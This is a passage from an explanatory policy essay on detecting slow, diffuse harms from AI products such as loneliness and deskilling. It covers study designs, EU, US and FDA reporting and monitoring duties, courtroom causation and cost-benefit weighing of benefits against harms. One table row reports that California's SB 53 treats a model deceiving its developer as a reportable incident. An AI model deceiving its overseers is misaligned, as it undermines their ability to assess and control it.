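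The proposal is untested. Monitors would need to know users' ages, which people can misstate. Session length also does not measure well-being. Williams and Scurrell warn against confusing age with generation. Today's 15-year-olds may react differently from 70-year-olds because they are young or because they grew up with smartphones, and researchers cannot tell which by comparing the two groups in a single year. They would have to follow people born in different years as they grow older.

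### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Even in a well-funded study, the product would keep changing. If OpenAI kept replacing its flagship model every 75 days, as it did in autumn 2026, participants surveyed once a year would use about five models between surveys. Researchers can partly deal with this by recording which version people used and studying features that last, such as memory between conversations. They could also treat an update as a natural experiment, but an update that reaches everyone at once leaves no comparison group.

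Dose is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a drug. Every 25 mg tablet contains the same amount of the drug, but two people who each spend an hour with the same chatbot may have completely different conversations, because it adapts to them. Parikh and colleagues describe this as many versions of one treatment. An average effect then depends on what people used the chatbot for, and may not apply to a group that uses it differently.

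One solution is to study access instead of use. The effect of giving a school a chatbot is well defined even if every pupil uses it differently, and whether to provide one is often the decision the school faces. The result applies only to similar schools, and it does not show which conversations did harm or good. Researchers must also allow for interference, since pupils affect each other.

The most practical obstacle is that AI companies hold the records. In medicine, pharmacies and insurers keep their own records, so a drug company cannot prevent a study by withholding its data. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists figures that governments could request, including the number of users, their sectors and regions, and what they use AI for. It cites the example of Britain's statistics office, which already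 receives pooled data from payment companies.

Stein and colleagues also describe the obstacles. Conversations can be extremely private, usage figures can help competitors, and somebody has to pay for the analysis. People who run an openly available model on their own computers may leave no central record. Totals by region would help only with comparisons between regions. To study individuals, researchers would have to link each person's chatbot use to their health data or survey answers, which would usually require that person's consent.

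### Releases that leave someone to compare

Most of these proposals start with a product people already use, but researchers could learn much more if companies planned the comparison before launch. Parikh and colleagues note that policy changes can create natural experiments, and some good opportunities have already passed. According to Rowe and colleagues, Character.AI introduced age restrictions for users under 18 in October 2025. A survey of 17- and 18-year-old users before and after that date could have shown whether losing access changed how lonely the younger group felt. Some 17-year-olds would have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot, but the two groups should otherwise have been fairly similar.

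A baseline survey before a change is one of the cheapest improvements. It should cover people who are likely to get the product and people who are not, and the same questions should be repeated afterwards. The American college health survey, for example, asked the same questions before and after Facebook arrived.

A staggered launch gives the most reliable comparison when the company chooses the order at random, but the schedule matters too. If a company launches in one region a month for ten months, the first region has had the product for nine months when the last one gets it. By then only the last region remains for comparison, and a harm that takes a year to develop would not have appeared anywhere. Launching in half the regions now and the other half a year later finds slow effects better, although it makes more people wait.

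Suppose a company divides its market into 40 regions, releases its product a year early in 20 of them, and measures the average loneliness in each region. By Lehr's formula, 20 regions per group can detect a difference of about 0.9 times the standard deviation (SD) between regions. If that SD is a tenth of the SD between individuals, this difference equals a change of about 0.09 individual SD in each person's loneliness. A baseline survey makes smaller effects detectable, because adjusting for the earlier averages leaves 1 − r² of the variance between regions, where r is the correlation between earlier and later averages. With r at 0.8, the detectable effect falls to about 0.05 SD, provided that each regional survey is large enough to measure its average precisely.

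A company that cannot delay a launch can still keep a long-term comparison group, or holdout. As in an A/B test, the company withholds a new feature from a small random share of users, but it does so for a year and surveys both groups about their lives as well as recording their clicks. This would suit features such as memory or a more human voice, but it would not show the effect of having a chatbot at all, because everyone in the test already has one.

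People in the holdout group might get the same feature from a competitor. If 40% did, and it affected them the same way, the measured difference would shrink to 60% of its true size. Detecting a true effect of 0.05 SD would then take about 17,800 people per group instead of 6,400. A company with 100 million users could withhold the feature from 0.5% of them, or 500,000 people, and would have enough answers if 4% completed the surveys. If the feature raised revenue per user by 10%, the company would give up about 0.05% of its revenue. It would also have to maintain two versions for a year. People who answer the surveys may also differ from those who don't.

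Facebook's early expansion shows that a staggered launch can reveal an effect on mental health, although it was not staggered for that purpose. Technology companies constantly run short A/B tests, but year-long tests designed to measure slow harms from AI appear to exist only as ideas. Companies have little commercial reason to try them, because a competitor could launch everywhere in the meantime and the findings might bring bad publicity.

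Withholding a product for research is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it does more good than harm. It is hardest to defend when the benefit is large and well established, as people could die if an AI system that reliably catches a fatal disease were delayed by a year. The comparison group should always receive security and safety fixes, even if this makes the product's effects harder to measure, and the company should agree in advance what evidence would end the experiment early. Companies run most A/B tests without asking each user, but they should ask for consent to a year-long study of mental health, and for a parent's consent too if the user is a child. If the study includes questions about depression, someone also has to read the answers promptly and offer help to anyone in danger.

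## What the law requires developers to look for

Companies have little commercial reason to run year-long tests for slow harms, so the law may determine whether anyone runs them. A simple way to compare AI laws is to ask whether each would have revealed a harm like the small effect of AI assistants on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. Nobody in their trial had suffered anything a doctor would record as an injury.

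### Reportable incidents

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report every "serious incident". These systems include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and safety-related AI in products such as medical devices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful general models to report "critical safety incidents". The FDA has long required manufacturers to report problems with medical devices, including those that use AI.

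| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
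| FDA device reports | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition excludes diffuse harms. If a chatbot pushed 280,000 people over a threshold for severe loneliness, its developer would not have to report it, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

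New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits cover how companies manage catastrophic risks, so auditors have no reason to check whether users have become lonelier.

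The European definition is broader. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a serious psychological disease as serious harm if it impairs someone's day-to-day functioning. It also counts indirect harm, such as when a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis because software misread a scan. But it describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, so harm from a companion chatbot that keeps someone talking all evening may not count if the chatbot is working as its designers planned.

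The AI Act also requires providers to report a "widespread infringement" within two days. This category covers breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of people in several countries, and the European Commission gives public health and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples. However, the draft guidance says that providers need to report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident, so they would still not have to report a small effect on millions of people.

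A further difficulty is that the timing of reports depends on what the company knows. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the consolidated text of the law, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day limit runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A company that never measures loneliness will not become aware of a change in it. Requiring companies to report incidents but not to investigate may even give them a reason not to look.

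### Monitoring high-risk systems

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements (European Commission, *Article 72*).

How much monitoring under Article 72 would reveal depends on what counts as performance. Polyp-detection software that marks polyps as accurately in its third year as in its first performs well, even if doctors have become worse at finding polyps without it. A regulator could argue for a wider reading, because the Act's requirements on human oversight mention the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Providers might then have to monitor over-reliance, which is at least close to deskilling. But Article 72 does not mention users' skills or well-being, and does not require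 a comparison group.

It is also unclear whether anyone has to comply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* says incident reporting came into force on 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same date for both duties where AI is part of a regulated product. A few days before that date, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what requirements they must meet, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, providers have a duty to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply to them.

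Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without monitoring under Article 72.

### Systemic risks of general-purpose models

Chatbots and coding assistants are not normally high-risk systems, but separate rules apply to the models behind them. These rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, includes foreseeable negative effects on public health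 and on "the society as a whole". This definition is easily wide enough to include loneliness, loss of skill or a decline in shared knowledge.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the four risks that every signatory must analyse: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories are also supposed to identify other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A conscientious developer could include loneliness, but one that left it out could probably defend that choice easily because the evidence is so uncertain.

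The code applies to models, not to the systems built on them, according to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), although signatories agree to consider the context in which a model operates. Slow harms may depend on product features such as persistent memory, a warm voice or notifications that prompt people to return.

Signatories to the code must watch news stories, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents and report them within 2 to 15 days (Future of Life Institute, 2025). This could bring a published study of harm to regulators' attention. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the code leaves open what makes an incident reportable. The legal paper *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's examples of systemic risk, which include major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors,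 are larger than an ordinary serious incident.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the European law most likely to reveal a slow harm, was written mainly for social media and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to be designated as one (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*) and has until the end of December 2026 to comply.

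Lawyers had debated whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because its legal classification should depend on what it does for its users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT.

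Under Article 34, OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of ChatGPT's design and use at least once a year, and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Those risks include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must cover harms that fall short of catastrophe, and the duty applies even if nobody has been injured. OpenAI must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit every year.

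The European Union's amendments make the DSA assessment the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine, ahead of the AI Act. They also let the Commission's AI Office order companies to give it access to their systems and to keep relevant data.

Even so, Article 34 does not specify how to measure an effect on well-being. OpenAI could satisfy it with a new year-long trial, or perhaps with a literature review and a table of likely risks. The auditor would find it hard to object to the cheaper option, because the law sets no minimum sample size, follow-up period or comparison group.

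Article 40 may be more useful. It lets independent researchers who pass a check by national authorities request a service's internal data to study systemic risks. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 give A/B test results as an example of such data. Researchers could not ask OpenAI for loneliness scores it has never collected, but with participants' consent, they could combine its usage records with their own surveys. They would then not have to rely on people's memories of how much they used ChatGPT.

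However, a companion app with two million devoted users falls far below the threshold of 45 million, even though its users may be at greater risk than ChatGPT's.

### When a regulator can order a study

Medical-device law goes further, because section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a moderate- or high-risk device after it goes on sale. The FDA can do this if, for example, the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, or if it expects many children to use the device. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan for the FDA's approval and 15 months to start the study. The agency can require up to three years of monitoring, or longer for some devices used in children.

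In 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study mesh implants for pelvic organ prolapse, and most stopped selling the implants instead. For high-risk devices, the agency can also require a study as a condition of approval.

The FDA put polyp-detection software in its moderate-risk class when it authorised the first such system in 2021, so it could in principle order a study under section 522. It is less certain that the study could cover deskilling, because the usual ground for an order is the consequences of a device's failure, and doctors' unaided detection may get worse even while the device works perfectly. The agency would have to argue that overlooked cancers are a consequence of device failure.

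FDA rules also make such a study easier to interpret, because a manufacturer generally needs new clearance before it significantly changes a device, unless the FDA has already approved a plan for the changes. A chatbot developer, by contrast, can replace the model halfway through a study. General-purpose chatbots are usually outside the FDA's reach, because a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment.

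### What a court can prove

Lawsuits can reveal some evidence of harms that regulators have not measured. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. The eight states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

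The first of these suits came more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The suits also concern easily visible harms, for which a lawyer can show a judge a conversation and what happened afterward. A suit could still uncover internal research on slower effects, as the litigation against Meta did.

In an ordinary injury case, the plaintiff must show that the product probably caused their own injury. Suppose a product multiplies a risk by R and its only effect is to add new cases. The probability that it caused any one exposed person's case is then

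(R − 1) / R

The probability that a drug caused a given user's heart attack, (R − 1)/R, exceeds 50% only if the relative risk R is above 2. In the VIGOR trial, rofecoxib appeared to multiply the risk of a heart attack by 5, so the probability was 80%. In the APPROVe trial, the relative risk was 1.92, which gives 48%, just short of "more likely than not". In 2011 the Texas Supreme Court overturned a verdict against Merck partly because the plaintiffs lacked adequate studies showing that rofecoxib at least doubled the risk for patients like theirs.

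For a diffuse harm, the probability is much lower. If a chatbot makes everyone 0.05 SD lonelier, the relative risk of severe loneliness is about 1.12. For each person the chatbot makes severely lonely, about eight others would have been severely lonely anyway. The probability that it caused any one person's severe loneliness is 11%, so each of them could lose in court even if everyone agreed on the total harm. The formula can understate this probability if the product also brings forward cases that would have happened later.

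A state that claims a company misled the public has an advantage, because its case usually depends on what the company said and knew, and it need not prove what made a particular user ill. But the claim must be about something the company said, and few companies make promises about whether their chatbots will make users slightly lonelier.

### Narrow and wide duties

Keeping incident reporting narrow helps companies know what to report and keeps the number of reports small enough for regulators to read. The European Commission argues that the focus on serious incidents has a "filtering function", without which authorities would receive a stream of reports that require no action.

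If OpenAI had to report every new case of depression among its 159.1 million European users, and 1% of them became depressed each year from all causes, authorities would receive about 4,400 reports a day. If ChatGPT had caused one case in fifty, about 87 of those daily reports would be of cases it caused, and nobody could tell them apart from the rest.

Broad duties also raise costs and reduce privacy. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because technical standards were late and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) favours more monitoring but warns that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom.

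They nevertheless want governments to compel companies to monitor their products after release and to give vetted researchers access. They argue that tests before release cannot properly assess harm to society, and that many uses of AI are impossible to predict. The monitoring they propose would track incidents as well as effects on employment, inequality and trust in information. They admit that monitoring has worked unevenly in other fields, and that in healthcare, incident reports help most when standard corrective actions follow.

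Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different harms. Narrow reports suit a death or a cyberattack, where one case is worth investigating. For a small effect on millions of people, more reports would add little, and a duty to measure would work better. That duty could apply only to the largest services, as the Digital Services Act does. It could require them to survey random samples of users who agree to take part, without reading anyone's conversations.

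Such a duty would need more detail than Article 34 provides. Otherwise, a company could comply by running a trial too small to detect the effect and publishing the reassuring result. Regulators would have to specify the smallest effect a study must be able to detect. They would also have to approve the study plan before work starts, as the FDA does for studies under section 522.

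## Uncounted benefits and the cost of waiting

A regulator that demands a large study before a release will catch more slow harms, but everyone the product would have helped has to wait. Their loss can be as widely spread and slow to appear as any harm. If an AI tutor would have helped a million children slightly, nobody can name a child who did worse without it. Critics of the FDA have made a similar argument about medicines for half a century. This is the most serious objection to the claim that deployment decisions favour release. Cautious institutions may instead delay too many releases, because people can see the harm done by an approved product more easily than the benefits lost while a product is held back.

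### The drug lag

In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market education group FEE, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the FDA has an incentive to delay new drugs. Newspapers can write about some of the people who die when it approves a bad drug. But when it fails to approve a good one, nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved, so the dead lie in an "invisible graveyard".

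Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* quotes his account that the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Econlib, an economics website, quotes a former FDA commissioner who said that Congress had held more hearings to criticise approvals than the agency could count.

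The "drug lag" is the delay between a medicine's arrival in other countries and its approval in the United States. It became a political issue after a 1962 law required companies to prove that new drugs worked. William Wardell and Louis Lasagna found that by the late 1960s new drugs were reaching patients abroad months or years before they reached Americans. The FDA ordered long animal studies of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, to investigate a possible risk. Critics replied that these drugs could save at least 10,000 lives a year.

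Other evidence weakens the case. The number of new American drugs fell in the 1960s, but the decline began before the law took effect, and other countries had a similar decline. The sociologists John Abraham and Courtney Davis found that American regulation had also delayed or kept out some risky medicines. The number of lives lost to a delay depends on how quickly doctors would have started prescribing the drug, which is hard to establish afterwards. The FDA has also made the opposite mistake, leaving rofecoxib on sale for four years after a trial had shown extra heart attacks.

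*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* proposes a way to compare the two errors, using sales to estimate a drug's value to society in each year between its approval and any withdrawal. Faster approval adds years of value, but may also let through more drugs that the FDA later withdraws. Few people have attempted such a calculation. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* says the existing evidence on the agency's policies would not be good enough to get a drug approved.

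### How many useless drugs to let through

After a drug trial, a regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. In a trial of fixed size, a stricter test makes false approvals rarer and false rejections more common. By convention, trials allow a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug and about a 20% chance of rejecting a useful one. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) write in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that medicine took these numbers from other industries, especially manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less damage.

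The final version of their analysis, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looks for the threshold that minimises the expected harm to patients. Leaving out the harm during the trial itself, that is

expected harm = N·(p₀·α·c₁ + p₁·β·c₂)

N is the number of patients the decision will affect. p₀ is the probability that the drug is useless and p₁ the probability that it works. α is the chance of approving a useless drug, and c₁ is the harm its side effects do to each patient. β is the chance of rejecting a useful drug, and c₂ is the harm to each patient who goes without it. The full analysis also counts the harm to trial participants who receive an ineffective treatment, which limits how large the trial should be, although a disease with more patients justifies a larger one.

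The best threshold is the point where tightening it further would cause as much harm from false rejections as it would prevent from false approvals. The table gives a simplified example for a drug with a 50% chance of working and a trial with 80% power at the usual threshold.

| Relative harm of the two errors | Best rate of false approvals | Resulting rate of false rejections |
|---|---:|---:|
| A false approval is five times as harmful | 2.4% | 20% |
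| Both are equally harmful | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| A false rejection is five times as harmful | 20% | 2.4% |

On these assumptions, the conventional 2.5% makes sense if approving a useless drug does about five times as much harm as rejecting a useful one.

Isakov and colleagues took the relative harms from US data on disease burden. For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the standard one. Only about 1% of patients with the most advanced form survive for five years, so rejecting a good drug would harm them far more than approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, side effects matter relatively more, and the best threshold was 1.2% to 1.5%. The 2015 version also gave thresholds of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The FDA's usual standard is therefore too strict for some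 diseases and too lenient for others.

A looser threshold could also change which drugs companies test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) assumes that the final phase of trials costs $50 million. At a threshold of 2.5%, a company that knew its drug was useless would make money on average only if approval were worth more than $2 billion. At 27.8%, $180 million would be enough. Companies might then submit more useless drugs, which would raise p₀, which Isakov and colleagues take as given. Lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay would discourage some companies.

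The FDA already has four programmes to speed up drugs for serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions that these programmes relax the statistical threshold. UCLA Anderson Review describes a later model that would also consider patients' alternatives, so that people who had exhausted other treatments could try riskier drugs. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine new results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, expresses disappointment that the first method the guidance proposes for setting the standard of success is still to match the false-positive rate.

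Nobody can sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, and the agency takes the blame for a bad one. A chatbot usually needs no such approval, and its developer earns money from an early release. The FDA may therefore be too cautious, while AI companies may not be cautious enough. Medical guideline panels differ from both because they neither sell the product nor control its release. Two of the three panels that considered AI for colonoscopy declined to recommend it.

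### What free AI is worth to its users

Most people pay little or nothing for AI tools, so neither companies' revenue nor gross domestic product (GDP) captures most of what users gain. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans a surplus of $97 billion in 2024. The companies' American revenue from it was about $7 billion. In his slides, Collis calculates the surplus by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month and by twelve months. *Accounting for free goods in GDP, and the economic value of generative AI* (2025), a post on an economics blog, notes that the surplus is only about 0.33% of American GDP.

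The $98 comes from a survey that Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) describe in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. They asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user. In March 2026 this was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the July total at $183 billion, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

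A typical user values AI much less than the $124.50 average suggests, since half would give it up for a month for about $11. The 12% who refused even $500 account for roughly $60 of that average, counting each at $500. Some may value AI at far more than that, while others may have refused only because the offer was hypothetical. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of public projects, warns that answers to such hypothetical questions are often biased or inconsistent. It recommends using them only where there is no robust evidence from people's actual choices.

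The method also assumes that people know what is good for them. Someone who depends on a chatbot would demand more money to give it up, and the survey would count that dependence as a benefit. People who gave up AI in the ChatGPT deactivation trial ended up slightly less lonely, though they may still have lost more than they gained, because AI was useful to them in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out "digital addiction" and any gain or loss of expertise.

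The estimate may also be too high if workers refuse to give up AI mainly because their colleagues would keep it, since that part of the value would disappear if everyone gave it up together. It may be too low if people forget the AI built into search engines and other services, or if a year without AI is worse for them than twelve separate months without it. Even if the true surplus is only a quarter of the estimate, it is several times the companies' revenue, so a company that considers only revenue could undervalue its product's benefits as well as overlook its harms.

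### A benefit and a harm in one unit

To compare money or time with a loss of wellbeing, an analyst needs a common unit. The British government uses the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

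The lower figure comes from health economics. The government values a year of life in full health at about £70,000. The Treasury assumes that people in full health have a life satisfaction of 8 and that a state as bad as death scores 1, so each of the seven points between them is worth about £10,000. The higher figure comes from research on income and life satisfaction, which implies that a point is worth average earnings of £30,673 divided by 1.96, or about £15,600. The official value is the midpoint of the rounded range. For example, the Treasury values a change from moderate to mild loneliness at £9,100 a year because surveys link it to a gain of 0.7 points, but it warns that cause and effect are unclear.

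Now suppose that an AI assistant saves each user 20 hours a year, worth £15 an hour, but may also lower each user's life satisfaction by 0.05 points. These inputs are invented. The benefit is £300 per user per year, and the harm, if it is real, is 0.05 × £13,000 = £650. If p is the probability that the harm is real, the expected net benefit in pounds is

300 − 650p

This is zero when p is 300/650, or 46%. Below that probability, releasing the assistant does more good than harm on average. The break-even point depends on the size of the possible loss and the value of a WELLBY:

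| Possible loss of life satisfaction | WELLBY worth £10,000 | WELLBY worth £13,000 | WELLBY worth £16,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 points | Always worth releasing | Always worth releasing | 94% |
| 0.05 points | 60% | 46% | 38% |
| 0.10 points | 30% | 23% | 19% |

Saving time may itself make people more satisfied, so the 0.05 points must be the loss before subtracting that gain. Otherwise, the analyst would count the gain twice.

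### What a better study would be worth

If the probability of harm is 20%, the expected net benefit is £170 per user per year, and a company that had to decide today should release the assistant. But there is a 20% chance that releasing it is a mistake, which would cost each user £350 a year (£650 − £300). Knowing in advance whether the assistant is harmful would therefore be worth 0.2 × £350 = £70 per user per year, or £700 million a year for 10 million users. Economists call this amount the expected value of perfect information.

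A real study can give the wrong answer. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points (also an invented figure), a study needs 25,600 people per group to detect a loss of 0.05 points, by Lehr's formula. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a real harm and a 2.5% chance of finding one that did not exist. If the company withdrew the assistant whenever the study found harm, the study would be worth

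0.2 × 0.8 × £350 − 0.8 × 0.025 × £300 = £50

per user per year. The first part is the gain from withdrawing a harmful product, and the second is the loss from withdrawing a harmless one by mistake.

A study with 500 people per group would be almost useless. It would have about a 6% chance of detecting the harm if it existed, so even a statistically significant finding would raise the probability of harm only from 20% to 37%. That is still below the 46% at which the company should withdraw the assistant.

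The cost of the large study depends on who waits for it. If all 10 million users waited a year, they would lose an expected £1.7 billion, which the study would take more than three years to recover at £50 per user per year. If only the 25,600 people in the comparison group waited, the loss would be about £4.4 million, and paying all 51,200 participants £50 each would add £2.6 million. At the same yearly rate, the study would recover both costs within a week of the result. This assumes that the finding still applies to the version on sale and that the company would act on it. Because the study compares individuals, it would also miss any harm to people who don't use the assistant.

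### Discounting, irreversibility and distribution

Governments usually give later effects less weight. The British government discounts most costs and benefits by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, but effects on health and wellbeing by 1.5%. Suppose the £300 benefit comes now and the £650 loss comes in 30 years, perhaps because people never learned a skill they later needed. At 1.5%, the loss counts as £416 today (650/1.015³⁰), and the break-even probability rises from 46% to 72%. At 3.5%, the loss counts as £232, less than the benefit, so releasing the assistant would seem worthwhile even if the harm were certain.

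Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommend a single rate of 3% for most projects, with no special rate for health. They suggest that the money value of health could grow by about 2% a year as incomes rise, so distant harms to health would not necessarily count for less than they do now. The government said in HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) that it would consider the recommendations and respond later.

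The calculation assumes that the harm ends when people stop using the assistant. If they had lost touch with friends and the loss of satisfaction lasted another five years, one year of use would cost £3,900 instead of £650, ignoring discounting. The break-even probability would fall to about 8%, so with a 20% chance of harm, the company should delay release until it knew more or try the assistant on a small group first. For choices that are hard to reverse, the Green Book suggests real options analysis, which is used to find ways to keep a project flexible as new information arrives. But waiting can also do permanent damage, since a patient who dies before a drug is approved cannot benefit from it.

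An average loss of 0.05 points could mean that everyone loses 0.05 points or that one user in twenty loses a whole point. At a fixed £13,000 per point, the total cost is the same. For changes above about half a point, the Treasury suggests an additional check, which allows for the fact that each extra pound adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. The compensation for a loss of L points is

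M·[exp(L/1.96) − 1]

where M is average income. With M at £30,673, someone who lost a whole point would need about £20,400. If this happened to one user in twenty, the average cost would be £1,020 per user and the break-even probability 29%. If everyone lost 0.05 points, the same formula would give £790 and 38%.

The people who gain may also be richer than those who lose. The Green Book allows analysts to weight a group's benefits by the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. If the time savings went to households with twice the national median income, the weight would be 0.41, and the £300 would count as £122. If the harm still counted in full, the break-even probability would fall from 46% to 19%.

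### Harms that people may refuse to price

A critic could reject this whole approach because weighing hours saved by some people against the loneliness of others treats friendship as something that can be bought, and a lonely child has not agreed to the exchange. WELLBYs are also a poor measure of some harms because they count only changes in life satisfaction. A person whom a chatbot flatters every day may be satisfied while believing more things that are false, and a society could lose much of its variety of ideas without anyone feeling less satisfied.

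But a company that refuses to put a price on a harm still has to decide whether to release the product, and it can easily end up treating the harm as zero. As a partial solution, the Green Book has analysts describe the effects they cannot price and work out how large these would have to be to change the decision. With a 20% chance of harm, the assistant has an expected net benefit of £170 per user per year. Someone who would give up more than £170 per user per year to preserve the variety of ideas should oppose the release, if the assistant does threaten that variety.

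British officials discard options that fail a project's basic requirements before they compare the costs and benefits of the rest. A regulator could set similar limits for AI, for example by ruling out any product that deceives children, however much time it saves their parents.
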